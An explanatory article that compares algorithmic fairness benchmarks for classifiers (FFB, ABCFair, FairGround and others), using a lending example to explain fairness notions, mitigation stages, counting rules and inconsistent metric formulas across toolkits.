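# Comparing Fairness Benchmarks: Coverage of Methods and Notions, and When Results Can Share a Table

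## What fairness methods are and what a benchmark does with them

Algorithmic fairness is a branch of machine-learning research that studies how automated decisions treat different groups of people. Much of it concerns classifiers, programs that learn from past records to predict a yes-or-no outcome, such as whether a borrower will repay or a defendant will be arrested again. A classifier can reproduce unequal treatment in the records it learns from, or make more mistakes about one group than about another. A fairness method, which many papers call a "bias mitigation method", is a procedure meant to shrink such differences. *Bias Mitigation for Machine Learning Classifiers* (Hort, Chen and colleagues, 2022) collected 341 publications on these methods for tabular data alone. The yearly count stayed below ten until 2016 and reached 46 in 2018.

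Researchers who propose a new fairness method usually test it with data, models and measurements they choose themselves, so their results are seldom comparable with anyone else's. A benchmark runs several methods under the same conditions and reports how accurate and how fair the resulting classifiers are. The small lending example below explains what "how fair" means.

### One bank, two groups, four notions of fairness

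An imaginary bank has 200 loan applicants, 100 under thirty and 100 older. Age group is the sensitive attribute, the characteristic that defines the groups being compared. Eighty of the older applicants and fifty of the younger ones would repay a loan. These shares, 80% and 50%, are the groups' base rates.

The bank cannot see who would repay. Its model reads each application and produces a score, an estimate of how likely repayment is, and the bank approves everyone whose score is above a cutoff. The score is a number between 0 and 1; the decision is a plain yes or no. Suppose one cutoff for all applicants gives this result:

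| | Older | Younger |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Applicants | 100 | 100 |
| Would repay | 80 | 50 |
| Approved, and would repay | 64 | 30 |
| Approved, and would default | 6 | 10 |
| Approval rate | 70% | 40% |
| True positive rate | 80% | 60% |
| False positive rate | 30% | 20% |
| Share of approved applicants who repay | 91% | 75% |

The true positive rate is the share of would-be repayers whom the bank approves (64 of 80, and 30 of 50). The false positive rate is the share of would-be defaulters whom it approves (6 of 20, and 10 of 50). Both definitions treat repayment as the positive outcome. Many credit datasets treat default as positive instead, which swaps false positives and false negatives. Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan (2023), in the chapter *Classification* of their textbook *Fairness and Machine Learning*, call this a frequent source of confusion, so it is worth checking which outcome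 is positive before reading any column with "true positive" in its heading.

A fairness notion is a statement of what should be equal across the groups. Write Y = 1 for an applicant who would repay, Ŷ = 1 for an approval, and A for the age group. Demographic parity asks for equal approval rates:

P(Ŷ = 1 | A = younger) = P(Ŷ = 1 | A = older)

Equal opportunity looks only at people who would repay, and asks that they have the same chance of a loan in both groups:

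P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 1, A = younger) = P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 1, A = older)

Equalized odds adds the same demand for people who would default, so that true and false positive rates both match:

P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = y, A = younger) = P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = y, A = older), for y = 1 and y = 0

Predictive parity turns the condition around. Among those whom the bank approves, the same share should repay:

P(Y = 1 | Ŷ = 1, A = younger) = P(Y = 1 | Ŷ = 1, A = older)

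The bank fails all four. Its approval rates differ by 30 percentage points, its true positive rates by 20, its false positive rates by 10, and its repayment rates among approved borrowers by 16. A fairness metric is a formula that turns gaps like these into one number, and a single notion can have several competing formulas.

People disagree about which notion of fairness to aim for. One argument for demographic parity is that all groups have an equal claim to the good being allocated. Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016) introduced equal opportunity and equalized odds in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*. They objected to demographic parity because a bank could satisfy it by choosing carefully in one group and carelessly in the other, and because a perfect predictor would violate it whenever base rates differ. Their own notions always permit a perfect predictor, but they depend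 entirely on Y, the recorded outcome. If the record of who defaulted is skewed against a group, equal error rates measured on that record don't mean much.

The choice of fairness notion affects profit even when the people and their scores stay the same. Hardt and colleagues took 301,536 American credit scores from 2003, with race as the sensitive attribute, and calculated the best cutoffs under each notion for a lender who profits only where at least 82% of borrowers avoid default. A single cutoff for everyone earned 99.3% of the maximum profit, compared with 92.8% for equal opportunity, 80.2% for equalized odds and 69.8% for demographic parity. Anyone reporting what fairness costs therefore has to specify the notion.

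The bank cannot satisfy every fairness notion at once when base rates differ between groups. Barocas and colleagues prove that, in this case, a classifier cannot satisfy both demographic parity and equalized odds unless its decisions are unrelated to repayment. *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (Chouldechova, 2017) shows that an imperfect classifier with predictive parity also cannot have both equal false positive rates and equal false negative rates across groups. *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2016) proves a similar result for scores. A score can match the true frequencies in each group, and also have the same average for repayers in both groups and the same average for defaulters in both groups, only if base rates are equal or prediction is perfect.

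Suppose the bank lowers the cutoff for younger applicants until it approves 40 of the 50 who would repay and 15 of the 50 who would not. Equalized odds now holds exactly, at 80% and 30% in both groups. But the bank still approves only 55% of younger applicants, compared with 70% of older ones, and 73% of approved younger borrowers repay, compared with 91% of older ones. So a method can lead in one fairness column of a table and trail in another without anyone having made a mistake.

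### Where a method can act

Deleting the age column rarely fixes the problem, because other columns, such as length of credit history, are correlated with age, and a model will infer age from them when that improves its predictions. Fairness methods therefore usually need the sensitive attribute at some point, if only to correct for it. They act at one of three stages.

Pre-processing changes the training data before any model sees it. A simple example is Reweighing, one of the methods in the software that Bellamy, Dey and colleagues (2018) present in *AI Fairness 360*. It leaves the records unchanged but gives each combination of group and outcome its own weight. The weight is the number of records expected if group and outcome were unrelated, divided by the actual number. Suppose the bank's past records have the same make-up as its applicants, so that 130 of 200 borrowers repaid. If age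 and repayment were unrelated, 65 younger borrowers would have repaid. Only 50 did, so each of them counts 1.3 times. An older borrower who repaid counts about 0.81 times, an older defaulter 1.75 and a younger defaulter 0.7. In the weighted data, 65% of each group repays. Reweighing requires access to training data that includes the sensitive attribute, so anyone who buys a finished model cannot use it. The owner of the data can use it, but if somebody else trains the model, they may reintroduce the bias.

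In-processing changes how the model is trained. Adversarial debiasing, for example, trains two neural networks together. The first predicts repayment. The second, the adversary, learns to infer the applicant's age group from the first network's output. *Fairlearn* (Weerts, Dudík and colleagues, 2023) describes its library's version, in which training rewards the first network for predicting repayment well and penalises it whenever the adversary succeeds. In-processing requires the raw data and control over the training code, and a given method often works only with certain kinds of model. But it usually doesn't need the sensitive attribute after training, so the bank need not ask new applicants their age.

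Post-processing leaves the model unchanged and adjusts its outputs. The method of Hardt and colleagues sets separate cutoffs for each group, as the bank did above. Equal opportunity needs one cutoff per group, while equalized odds may need two, in which case the bank approves applicants above the upper one, refuses those below the lower one and tosses a weighted coin for those in between. To find the cutoffs, the bank needs past scores, outcomes and group membership, but not the other columns or access to the model's internals. To apply them, it must know every new applicant's age group when it decides, and openly hold the groups to different standards. Defrance, Buyl and De Bie (2024) note in *ABCFair* that this is often infeasible in practice.

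In-processing is the most common approach in the literature. Of the 341 publications that Hort and colleagues gathered, 212 use it, 123 use pre-processing and 56 use post-processing (the counts overlap because 70 publications combine stages). Han, Chi and colleagues (2023), in *FFB*, test only in-processing methods, partly because they consider intervening in the learning algorithm more effective. But Barocas and colleagues cite a theorem that adjusting the cutoffs of an optimal score, which is a form of post-processing, gives the best possible classifier under equalized odds. Nobody has an exactly optimal score, so the theorem doesn't settle which approach works better on real data. A benchmark should be able to settle this, but only if it records what information each method had access to, since a method that reads age at decision time, for example, has information that its competitors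 lack.

### From a raw file to a reported score

A pipeline turns the bank's raw file into the number in a published table through a series of steps, each of which involves a choice. *Bias Begins with Data* (Simson, Fabris and colleagues, 2025) presents a Python package that makes many of these choices explicit, so the package's options are a convenient guide to the early steps.

Someone first decides which columns to keep. The package can then handle missing values by dropping the columns that contain them, dropping the affected rows, or filling them in, with the median for numbers and a placeholder for categories. This choice can affect fairness. If younger applicants leave "income" blank more often, dropping rows removes a larger share of them. If those removed are also the less creditworthy ones, the base rates shift before any model is trained.

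The researcher then has to divide the outcome into two classes. If the bank's file records "paid", "paid late" and "written off", the researcher must decide which class "paid late" belongs to. Sensitive attributes may also need to be divided into groups, and splitting age at 25 gives different groups from splitting it at 30. If the file also records sex, the researcher can examine the two attributes separately or combine them into groups such as younger women. A dataset together with one such choice of sensitive attributes is called a scenario.

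Text categories then have to become numbers, usually one yes/no column per category. By default, the package allows at most 200 distinct values in a text column and groups the rarer ones together.

The researcher then splits the records into a training set for fitting the model, a validation set for tuning it, and a test set that stays untouched until the end. Bellamy and colleagues used 50%, 20% and 30% of the records for these sets, and repeated everything over 25 random splits.

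Next, the benchmark trains the base model at least twice, once without a fairness method, to get the unmitigated baseline, and once with the method. Tuning also happens at this stage. Bellamy and colleagues, for example, used the validation part to pick the cutoff with the highest balanced accuracy, which is the average of the shares of repayers and defaulters that the model gets right. Many methods also have a parameter that controls how strongly they push towards fairness. Each value of the parameter gives an operating point with its own accuracy and fairness violation, and varying the parameter across its range traces a trade-off curve.

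The last step is to measure fairness on the test data, using either the model's yes-or-no decisions or the scores behind them. Defrance and colleagues do both, because a loan officer who sees the scores may never apply the model's cutoff.

A benchmark repeats this process many times. Simson and colleagues ran seven fairness methods and a baseline on 136 scenarios with five random splits each, for a total of 5,440 trained models. Results can differ widely when researchers use different pipelines. Han and colleagues compared the accuracy reported in earlier fairness papers on Adult, a census dataset widely used for predicting income, and found a spread of 0.17 on a scale from 0 to 1. This spread is larger than many of the effects that fairness papers try to measure.

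### Toolkits, suites and corpora

Three kinds of resource supply the parts of such a pipeline, and papers often list them side by side. A toolkit is a library of methods and metrics that people run on their own data and models. Examples are AI Fairness 360 (AIF360), from IBM, and Fairlearn, which began at Microsoft. A benchmark suite fixes the datasets, methods, metrics and code, and reports how the methods compare. *A comparative study of fairness-enhancing interventions in machine learning* (Friedler, Scheidegger and colleagues, 2018) is an early example, and FFB (the Fair Fairness Benchmark) and ABCFair are later ones. A dataset corpus supplies documented data and the code to prepare it, and users choose the methods themselves. One example is the FairGround collection (Simson and colleagues), which has 44 tabular datasets.

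In practice, Friedler and colleagues' code leaves fewer choices to the user than AIF360 does. According to the code's page on PyPI, the Python package index, it comes with preprocessed copies of the datasets and a single script that writes out the metrics for each one, so everyone who runs it makes the same choices. People who use AIF360 may share only the implementation of a method.

The categories overlap. Bellamy and colleagues used AIF360 to run their own comparison, and Simson and colleagues did the same with FairGround. ABCFair takes most of its ten methods from other packages, including Exponentiated Gradient from Fairlearn, Learning Fair Representations from AIF360, and two from FFB. So when a method appears in two suites, they may be running the same code under different conditions, or different code that shares a name.

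### The coverage table and the results table

One kind of table for comparing benchmarks, the coverage table, has one row per suite and counts the suite's methods and fairness notions. In the coverage table by Defrance and colleagues, their own suite has four pre-processing methods, five in-processing methods, one post-processing method and seven notions. FFB has six in-processing methods and six notions, and the suite of Friedler and colleagues has one pre-processing method, three in-processing methods and seven notions. These counts depend on what is treated as a single method or notion, and they go out of date. AIF360 had nine mitigation algorithms in 2018, while *OxonFair* (2024), a paper on a rival toolkit, lists twelve for AIF360.

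A results table has one row of scores per method, and the natural first row is the unmitigated baseline. In FFB's results for Adult with sex as the sensitive attribute, the baseline has an accuracy of 85.4%, a demographic parity gap of 16.7 points and an equal opportunity gap of 7.9 points. With race as the sensitive attribute, the accuracy is 85.2%, the demographic parity gap is 12.2 points and the equal opportunity gap is 8.8 points. The baseline is therefore less fair by sex on demographic parity and appears slightly less fair by race on equal opportunity, but the equal opportunity figures vary by about three points over the ten runs, too much to order them with any confidence.

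All of those numbers come from one pipeline. Many results tables, especially in surveys and in papers that propose a new method, combine rows from several pipelines. A row copied from another suite depends on that suite's data cleaning, split, base model, tuning and formulas, and the table usually shows none of these.

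## Counting what a benchmark covers

A coverage table helps readers find which suites have tested a method, or which suite would suit a new project. The table by Defrance and colleagues covers ABCFair, FFB, the suite of Friedler and colleagues, and five other benchmarks. In 2019, Cardoso and colleagues generated synthetic datasets from statistical models of real ones to vary the amount of bias. Biswas and Rajan applied fairness methods in 2020 to highly rated models from Kaggle, a site for machine-learning competitions. Fairea, which Hort, Zhang and colleagues published in 2021, compares methods with a crude baseline that changes a model's decisions at random. In the same year, Islam and colleagues asked whether sensible tuning could make models fairer without making them less accurate. Cruz and Hardt compared earlier methods in 2024 with the simple alternative of setting a separate cutoff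 for each group.

| Benchmark | Pre-processing | In-processing | Post-processing | All methods | Fairness notions | Multiple sensitive attributes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cardoso and colleagues | 5 | 0 | 0 | 5 | 3 | no |
| Friedler and colleagues | 1 | 3 | 0 | 4 | 7 | yes |
| Biswas and Rajan | 2 | 2 | 3 | 7 | 6 | yes |
| Fairea | 3 | 2 | 3 | 8 | 2 | no |
| Islam and colleagues | 0 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 4 | yes |
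| FFB | 0 | 6 | 0 | 6 | 6 | no |
| Cruz and Hardt | 2 | 3 | 1 | 6 | 3 | yes |
| ABCFair | 4 | 5 | 1 | 10 | 7 | yes |

The original table has no column for totals or for the number of datasets. Defrance and colleagues state that a benchmark gets credit for a notion only once, however many formulas it uses to measure it, but they give no rule for counting methods.

A "yes" in the last column seems to mean that a benchmark considers several sensitive attributes together. FFB has a "no" there, even though Han and colleagues tested most of their datasets with two sensitive attributes. They took the attributes one at a time and reduced each to two groups.

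Simson and colleagues published a second coverage table, which compares FairGround with four other libraries. One of these, Aequitas Flow, is a toolkit for running fairness experiments.

| Library | Datasets | Methods |
| --- | --- | --- |
| ABCFair | 7 (5) | 10 |
| Aequitas Flow | 11 (11) | 10 |
| AIF360 | 8 (8) | 15 |
| Fairlearn | 6 (4) | 6 |
| FairGround | 44 | 7 |

Simson and colleagues don't explain the numbers in brackets, which probably count the datasets that FairGround also contains. In another comparison, they used only seven of AIF360's eight datasets, but they mention that FairGround has the eighth too, which fits the "8 (8)".

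Only ABCFair appears in both tables, and they agree that it has ten methods.

### How many methods and notions does FFB have?

Han and colleagues describe eight training procedures in their paper on FFB. One is the unmitigated baseline, and the other seven are fairness methods: DiffDP, DiffEopp, DiffEodd, PRemover, HSIC, AdvDebias and LAFTR. A copy of the code's documentation on Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source software, lists the same seven. The paper's main comparison of accuracy and fairness includes five of them, leaving out DiffEopp and DiffEodd. Defrance and colleagues count six fairness methods in FFB.

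The benchmark's methods can reasonably be counted as seven or five, depending on whether DiffDP, DiffEopp and DiffEodd are treated as three methods or one. All three use the same technique, adding a penalty to training for a gap between groups, but each targets a different fairness notion. DiffDP penalizes gaps in approval rates, DiffEopp penalizes gaps in true positive rates, and DiffEodd penalizes gaps in both true and false positive rates.

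It is less clear where six comes from. The five methods plus the baseline would make six, but Defrance and colleagues leave the baseline out of their own count of ten methods. They also count Fairret Norm as one method, although it can target any of seven notions. Counted the same way, FFB has five methods.

The notions are easier to reconstruct. Han and colleagues mention nine fairness metrics in their introduction, define eight in the main text and define ten in an appendix. The eight in the main text are these, with the lending example from the previous section to show what each one compares:

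| FFB metric | What it compares between groups | Notion |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Demographic parity | approval rates, as a difference | demographic parity |
| p-rule | approval rates, as a ratio | demographic parity |
| Area between CDF curves | the whole distribution of scores | demographic parity |
| Equality of opportunity | approval rates among would-be repayers | equal opportunity |
| Equalized odds | approval rates among repayers and among defaulters | equalized odds |
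| Predictive parity | repayment rates among approved applicants | predictive parity |
| Balance for the positive class | average scores of would-be repayers | balance, positive class |
| Balance for the negative class | average scores of would-be defaulters | balance, negative class |

The first three rows measure departures from the same notion, so the eight metrics count as six notions under the rule of Defrance and colleagues, which matches their table. The count depends on which list of metrics is used. The appendix adds equal accuracy and equal AUC (a measure of how well the scores rank people), which would bring the count to eight notions. In the table where Han and colleagues check each dataset for bias, they report five metrics that cover only three notions.

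FFB would have five notions instead of six if we counted them the way Defrance and colleagues do for ABCFair. They treat equal opportunity on yes-or-no decisions and equal opportunity on scores as one notion with two output formats. The score version compares the average scores of people with a positive outcome, which is the same quantity as FFB's balance for the positive class, so equal opportunity and balance for the positive class would count as one notion.

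Although ABCFair covers seven notions and FFB covers six, ABCFair does not cover every notion in FFB. It includes equal F1 scores, which FFB lacks, but not equalized odds, which FFB has.

### Concepts and implementations

Most disagreements about the number of methods arise because some people count ideas and others count pieces of software. In FFB, for example, Han and colleagues cite five papers for one entry, AdvDebias (their version of adversarial debiasing), and a single paper for three other entries, DiffDP, DiffEopp and DiffEodd.

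Counting concepts is useful for finding out whether anyone has tested an idea, but counting implementations is more useful for reproducing a score. AIF360, Fairlearn and FFB each have their own code for adversarial debiasing, for example, which makes one concept but three implementations. Han and colleagues print all three versions side by side to show that FFB's is easier to modify. The listings differ a lot. AIF360's uses TensorFlow and FFB's uses PyTorch, which are separate libraries for building neural networks.

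Closely related methods can be hard to count. ABCFair includes Exponentiated Gradient, and FairGround's experiments include Grid Search Reduction. Both come from a 2018 paper by Agarwal and colleagues, who reduce fair classification to a series of ordinary classification problems with weighted records, but the two methods search for a solution in different ways. They can be counted as one method or two, as long as the person building the table makes the same choice in every row. A column naming the software package, like the one in Defrance and colleagues' list of methods, lets readers recount for themselves.

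Names are an unreliable way to tell whether two frameworks are the same. *Revisiting Pre-processing Group Fairness* (Oldfield, Xu and Kandanaarachchi, 2025) presents a framework called FairPrep, which has four pre-processing methods and five datasets. Schelter, He and colleagues had already used that name for a different framework in 2019. A table row for FairPrep should therefore include the year, and anyone merging two tables should check that their FairPrep rows describe the same framework.

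FairGround has a similar problem within a single paper. In the main text, Simson and colleagues call their post-processing method "Group-Specific Thresholds" and cite Hardt and colleagues. In an appendix table, the only post-processing method is "CalibratedEqOdds". AIF360, which supplied the code for the experiments, has an algorithm called calibrated equalized odds, but it is different from Hardt and colleagues' method. One of the two names may be a mistake. Until someone checks the experiment code, it is safe to count one post-processing method for FairGround in a coverage table, but not to say which one.

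### In the code, in the experiments, in the paper

A suite's software can contain methods that its developers never ran, and they can run methods without publishing the results. The methods column in the table by Simson and colleagues mixes counts of methods contained and methods run. It lists 15 for AIF360, which is the number in the library, and seven for FairGround, which is the number that Simson and colleagues ran in their experiments. All seven were run with code from AIF360, and FairGround contributes no methods of its own, so the two counts are not comparable.

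The 2025 FairPrep software includes four methods and five datasets, which make 20 combinations. Oldfield and colleagues print results for 12 of them, on three datasets, and these results describe only the altered training data, before a model is trained on it. They show the effect on a trained model for just one combination, Reweighing on the Adult dataset with logistic regression. They leave out the rest for lack of space and point readers to the code. The framework may well work for all 20 combinations, but there are very few published scores to compare with.

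ABCFair's results are more complete, but most of them are in the code repository. Defrance, Buyl and De Bie (2024) calculate in *Supplementary material* that their experiments can fill 98 tables, one for each combination of dataset, notion and output format. The paper itself has three, all on the task of predicting who has public health insurance. Defrance and colleagues tried five fairness strengths per method on every task, and for the insurance task they picked two to six extra ones by hand to fill gaps in the tables.

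A careful coverage table would therefore record how many methods the software contains, how many the developers ran, and how many have published results. FFB contains seven methods. Han and colleagues probably ran all seven, because they give the range of settings they tried for each. They published results for five in the main comparison and three in the comparison on text data.

### Datasets and variants

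Simson and colleagues say ABCFair has seven datasets, while Defrance and colleagues list six. The difference almost certainly comes from SchoolPerformance, a dataset of 856 students with two sets of labels. One set records how the students really did, and the other records people's guesses about whether each student would succeed, based on some facts about that student. Defrance and colleagues train on the guesses and evaluate on both sets. In the notes to their code, they describe this as "6 datasets (+ 1 from the unbiased labels in SchoolPerformance)", and the program that produces the tables offers seven dataset names.

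The other five datasets in ABCFair are prediction tasks from one source, the American Community Survey (ACS), a large household survey by the US Census Bureau. The tasks include, for instance, predicting who earns more than $50,000 and who commutes for longer than 20 minutes. FFB includes the same five tasks among its 14 datasets. Three more of the 14 use a single collection of 202,599 celebrity photographs, one to predict whether the person is smiling, one whether they have wavy hair and one whether they look attractive.

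Grouping every task, variant and reduced copy with its original changes the picture:

| Suite | Dataset entries | Separate sources |
| --- | --- | --- |
| FairGround | 44 | 22 |
| FFB | 14 | 8 |
| ABCFair | 6 | 2 |
| FairPrep (2025) | 5 | 5 |

FairGround's 44 entries include ten from the ACS, because each of the five tasks comes in a full and a small version. Another four come from a Portuguese bank's marketing records, and four from a German credit dataset. Simson and colleagues list variants separately because papers often use one name for datasets with different rows and columns. This is the right choice for reproducing an experiment, but the number of sources better indicates how varied the evidence is. ABCFair falls below FairPrep when sources are counted instead of datasets.

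Neither count is perfect, because two tasks from the same survey can pose quite different problems for a fairness method, and two unrelated datasets can be nearly useless for the same reason. On the ACS task of predicting who has recently moved, Han and colleagues found that the unmitigated baseline has a demographic parity gap of less than 0.2 percentage points for both sex and race, which leaves a fairness method almost nothing to reduce.

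### Notions measured and notions targeted

Defrance and colleagues measure ABCFair's seven notions for every method, but most of the methods cannot target most of those notions. The grid below shows which notions each method can target, according to the list in their paper. "False positives" means equal false positive rates, and "accuracy" means equal accuracy in all groups.

| Method | Stage | Demographic parity | Equal opportunity | False positives | Accuracy | Predictive parity |
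| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Data Repairer | pre | yes | – | – | – | – |
| Label Flipping | pre | – | – | – | – | – |
| Prevalence Sampling | pre | – | – | – | – | – |
| Learning Fair Representations | pre | yes | – | – | – | – |
| Fairret Norm | in | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Fairret KL | in | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| LAFTR | in | – | – | – | yes | – |
| Prejudice Remover | in | yes | – | – | – | – |
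| Exponentiated Gradient | in | yes | yes | yes | yes | – |
| Error Parity | post | yes | yes | yes | – | – |

The grid leaves out two of the seven notions. One requires equal false omission rates, the share of refused applicants who would have repaid. The other requires equal F1 scores, which combine the true positive rate with the share of approved applicants who repay. Only the two Fairret methods can target either notion.

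Ten methods and seven notions make 70 pairs, and the methods can target 25 of these. Seven methods can target demographic parity, but only four can target equal opportunity and two predictive parity. The two that can target predictive parity come from the same package, which ABCFair's creators also developed. A bank that wants predictive parity would see "10 methods, 7 notions" in the coverage table but could, in effect, choose only from one team's work. Of the four pre-processing methods, two can target only demographic parity and two target no particular notion.

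LAFTR and Error Parity have a further target, which Defrance and colleagues write as "tpr + tnr" (true positive rate and true negative rate). This is presumably equalized odds, because groups with equal true negative rates also have equal false positive rates. Equalized odds is not among the seven notions that ABCFair measures, but a user could check it by looking at the results for equal opportunity and equal false positive rates together.

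The "yes" for multiple sensitive attributes also means different things for different methods. Nine of the ten methods can handle more than two groups, so a user can run them on combined groups such as younger women. Only the two Fairret methods can reduce gaps by age and by sex at the same time without combining the two attributes.

An empty cell in the grid means that a method cannot aim directly at that notion, but the method may still reduce violations of it. Defrance and colleagues found that LAFTR and Prejudice Remover both reduced violations of equal opportunity, though neither can aim at it directly. In their hardest test on the insurance data, a model had to keep violations of equal opportunity below a set limit for sex, age and race at once. Three of the four pre-processing methods had no setting that met any of the limits tested. Prejudice Remover did meet a limit, with an AUC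 of 79.2%, compared with 81.2% for the unmitigated baseline. The grid is best used to identify fair comparisons. If one method can aim for a notion and another cannot, better results for the first on that notion are weak evidence that it is better in general.

### Choosing a suite from the table

Coverage tables help readers find a suite that fits a particular need. For example, a bank that has bought a finished model needs post-processing methods. In the first table above, Biswas and Rajan have three, as does Fairea, while ABCFair, the largest of the eight, has only one and FFB has none. If the bank also cares about several sensitive attributes together, Biswas and Rajan are the better starting point.

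The tables can also help check claims of novelty. Oldfield and colleagues write that, to the best of their knowledge, theirs is the first benchmarking study specifically about group fairness through pre-processing. That claim is doubtful because Defrance and colleagues count five pre-processing methods, and no methods of any other kind, in the 2019 benchmark by Cardoso and colleagues.

The choice of which studies to include in such a table matters as much as the counting rules. Defrance and colleagues describe ABCFair's coverage as on par with prior work, and it has the most methods of the eight benchmarks in their table. But the table omits a wider 2023 study by Zhenpeng Chen and colleagues, *A Comprehensive Empirical Study of Bias Mitigation Methods for Machine Learning Classifiers*, which compared 17 methods on eight decision tasks with four fairness metrics. It also omits two studies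 from 2021: a large comparison by Agrawal and colleagues, which Simson and colleagues cite, and a benchmark of adversarial methods by Reddy and colleagues, which Han and colleagues discuss. So a blank in a coverage table may only mean that its compilers didn't look at a study that would have filled it.

A larger suite is not necessarily more reliable. More methods usually mean less computing time for each. ABCFair has more methods than FFB. Both include LAFTR, but Defrance and colleagues tried five fairness strengths for it on most datasets in ABCFair, while Han and colleagues tried ten in FFB. A coverage table doesn't show how many strengths each team tried or whether any methods crashed. Adding or dropping methods can also change how the remaining ones rank.

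The case for covering many datasets is stronger than the case for covering many methods. Simson and colleagues checked which of their seven methods ever came first within a given set of datasets. Three of the methods never came first on Adult, COMPAS (a dataset for predicting whether defendants will reoffend) or German Credit, the three datasets that fairness papers use most. Across all 44 datasets, every method came first at least once by their equalized odds metric. A researcher who tested only on the usual three might have dismissed methods that do well elsewhere. However, using 44 datasets also gives each method many more chances to come first by luck.

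## Checking that two benchmarks measure the same fairness

Two benchmarks can both list equalized odds in a coverage table and still report numbers on different scales. To measure how far predictions depart from a fairness notion, researchers have to choose a formula, which groups to compare, and whether to use the model's scores or its yes-or-no decisions. Depending on those choices, the same predictions can look nearly fair or badly unfair.

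### One set of predictions, several scores

Suppose the bank has two groups of 200 applicants, A and B, and half of each group would repay. Its model has a true positive rate of 0.80 for A and 0.70 for B, and a false positive rate of 0.10 for A and 0.30 for B.

| | Group A | Group B | Everyone |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Applicants | 200 | 200 | 400 |
| Would repay | 100 | 100 | 200 |
| Approved, and would repay | 80 | 70 | 150 |
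| Approved, and would default | 10 | 30 | 40 |
| Approval rate | 0.45 | 0.50 | 0.475 |

The demographic parity difference is the larger approval rate minus the smaller, 0.50 − 0.45 = 0.05. The demographic parity ratio is the smaller divided by the larger, 0.45 / 0.50 = 0.90. ABCFair has a third formula. Defrance and colleagues divide each group's rate by the rate for everyone, subtract 1, and keep the largest result, ignoring its sign:

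max over groups g of | rate(g) / rate(everyone) − 1 |

Here 0.45 / 0.475 is about 0.947 and 0.50 / 0.475 is about 1.053, so the violation is about 0.053. This is close to the plain difference of 0.05 only because the overall approval rate is near one half. With approval rates of 5% and 10%, the difference would still be 0.05, but ABCFair's formula would give 0.33.

For equal opportunity, the difference is 0.80 − 0.70 = 0.10. Equalized odds involves two gaps, 0.10 in true positive rates and 0.20 in false positive rates, which can be combined in several ways. The larger gap is 0.20, and the mean of the two is 0.15. If we keep the signs and subtract group A's rates from group B's, the gaps are −0.10 and +0.20, and their mean is 0.05.

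The two main toolkits offer most of these formulas, under the following names:

| Formula | Value here | Name in Fairlearn | Name in AIF360 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gap in approval rates | 0.05 | `demographic_parity_difference` | `statistical_parity_difference` (signed) |
| Ratio of approval rates | 0.90 | `demographic_parity_ratio` | `disparate_impact` (0.90 or 1.11) |
| Gap in true positive rates | 0.10 | `true_positive_rate_difference` | `equal_opportunity_difference` (signed) |
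| Larger of the two equalized odds gaps | 0.20 | `equalized_odds_difference` | `equalized_odds_difference` |
| Mean of the two gaps, without signs | 0.15 | `equalized_odds_difference` with `agg='mean'` | `average_abs_odds_difference` |
| Mean of the two gaps, with signs | 0.05 or −0.05 | none | `average_odds_difference` |

In AIF360, the user names a privileged and an unprivileged group, and the library subtracts the privileged group's rate from the unprivileged group's or divides by it. Its differences can therefore be negative and its ratios can exceed 1. Fairlearn doesn't require these labels. For example, the tutorial *Group Fairness Metrics* uses Fairlearn to take the largest difference and the smallest ratio between groups. Anyone merging results from the two libraries has to drop the sign from AIF360's differences and invert any ratio above 1.

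Metric names are also inconsistent. Fairlearn's *Common fairness metrics* gives "disparate impact" as another name for demographic parity, while AIF360 uses it for the ratio. A value of 0.90 in a "disparate impact" column is quite good if it is a ratio and very bad if it is a difference. AIF360 also has a second name for the unsigned mean, `average_odds_error`, in the part of the library that follows the conventions of scikit-learn, a popular machine-learning package.

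Even the same Fairlearn function can give different values. By default it compares groups with each other, but with `method='to_overall'` it compares each group with everyone. In the example, this lowers the demographic parity difference from 0.05 to 0.025 and the equalized odds difference from 0.20 to 0.10. Fairlearn also has an equalized odds ratio, which is the smaller of the true positive rate ratio and the false positive rate ratio. Here these are 0.875 and 0.33, so the result is 0.33.

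### Why the signed average misleads

The signed average is a poor measure of equalized odds because the gaps in true positive rate and false positive rate can cancel. Suppose a model gets every applicant in group A right and every applicant in group B wrong. Group A has a true positive rate of 1 and a false positive rate of 0, and group B has the reverse. The differences are −1 and +1, so their average is 0. According to the AIF360 documentation, a value of 0 "indicates equality of odds", but here both gaps are as large as they can be.

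When half of a group would repay, its approval rate is the average of its true and false positive rates. The signed average is therefore the demographic parity difference the model would have if half of each group would repay. Half of each group would repay in the worked example, so the signed average and the demographic parity difference both equal 0.05.

When a contributor proposed adding the AIF360 metric to Fairlearn, Miro Dudík pointed out in the public code discussion, *ENH added agg argument to equalized odds difference and ratio*, that AIF360 lets differences of opposite sign cancel. He suggested averaging absolute values instead, which became the `agg` option. Another reviewer worried that any average lets a very low error rate of one kind make up for a very high rate of the other, and generally recommends reporting the two rates separately. Two columns take little space in a results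 table, and readers can compute every version of the metric from them.

In April 2024 an AIF360 user opened an issue arguing that the library wrongly presents the signed average as a relaxed form of equalized odds. Holistic AI's toolkit also includes the metric, and its documentation page, *holisticai.bias.metrics.average_odds_diff*, lists values between −0.1 and 0.1 as acceptable. The worked example would pass with a value of 0.05, although defaulters in group B are three times as likely to get a loan as defaulters in group A.

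### Formulas in published suites

Simson and colleagues report an "equalized odds difference" for FairGround. The formula they print is the largest true positive rate of any group minus the smallest:

max over g of P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 1, S = g) − min over g of P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 1, S = g)

This definition doesn't use false positive rates, so it is the equal opportunity difference. In the worked example it gives 0.10, while Fairlearn's similarly named function gives 0.20. Simson and colleagues use the abbreviation EOD, which fits both names and may have caused the mix-up.

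The mistake may be only in the printed formula. Simson and colleagues list their software but don't name the code that computed the metrics. If they called a library function for equalized odds, their results are right. Until someone reads the experiment code to find out, FairGround's equalized odds results don't belong in the same column as other benchmarks', and the finding that each of its seven methods came first on some dataset by this metric may be about equal opportunity instead.

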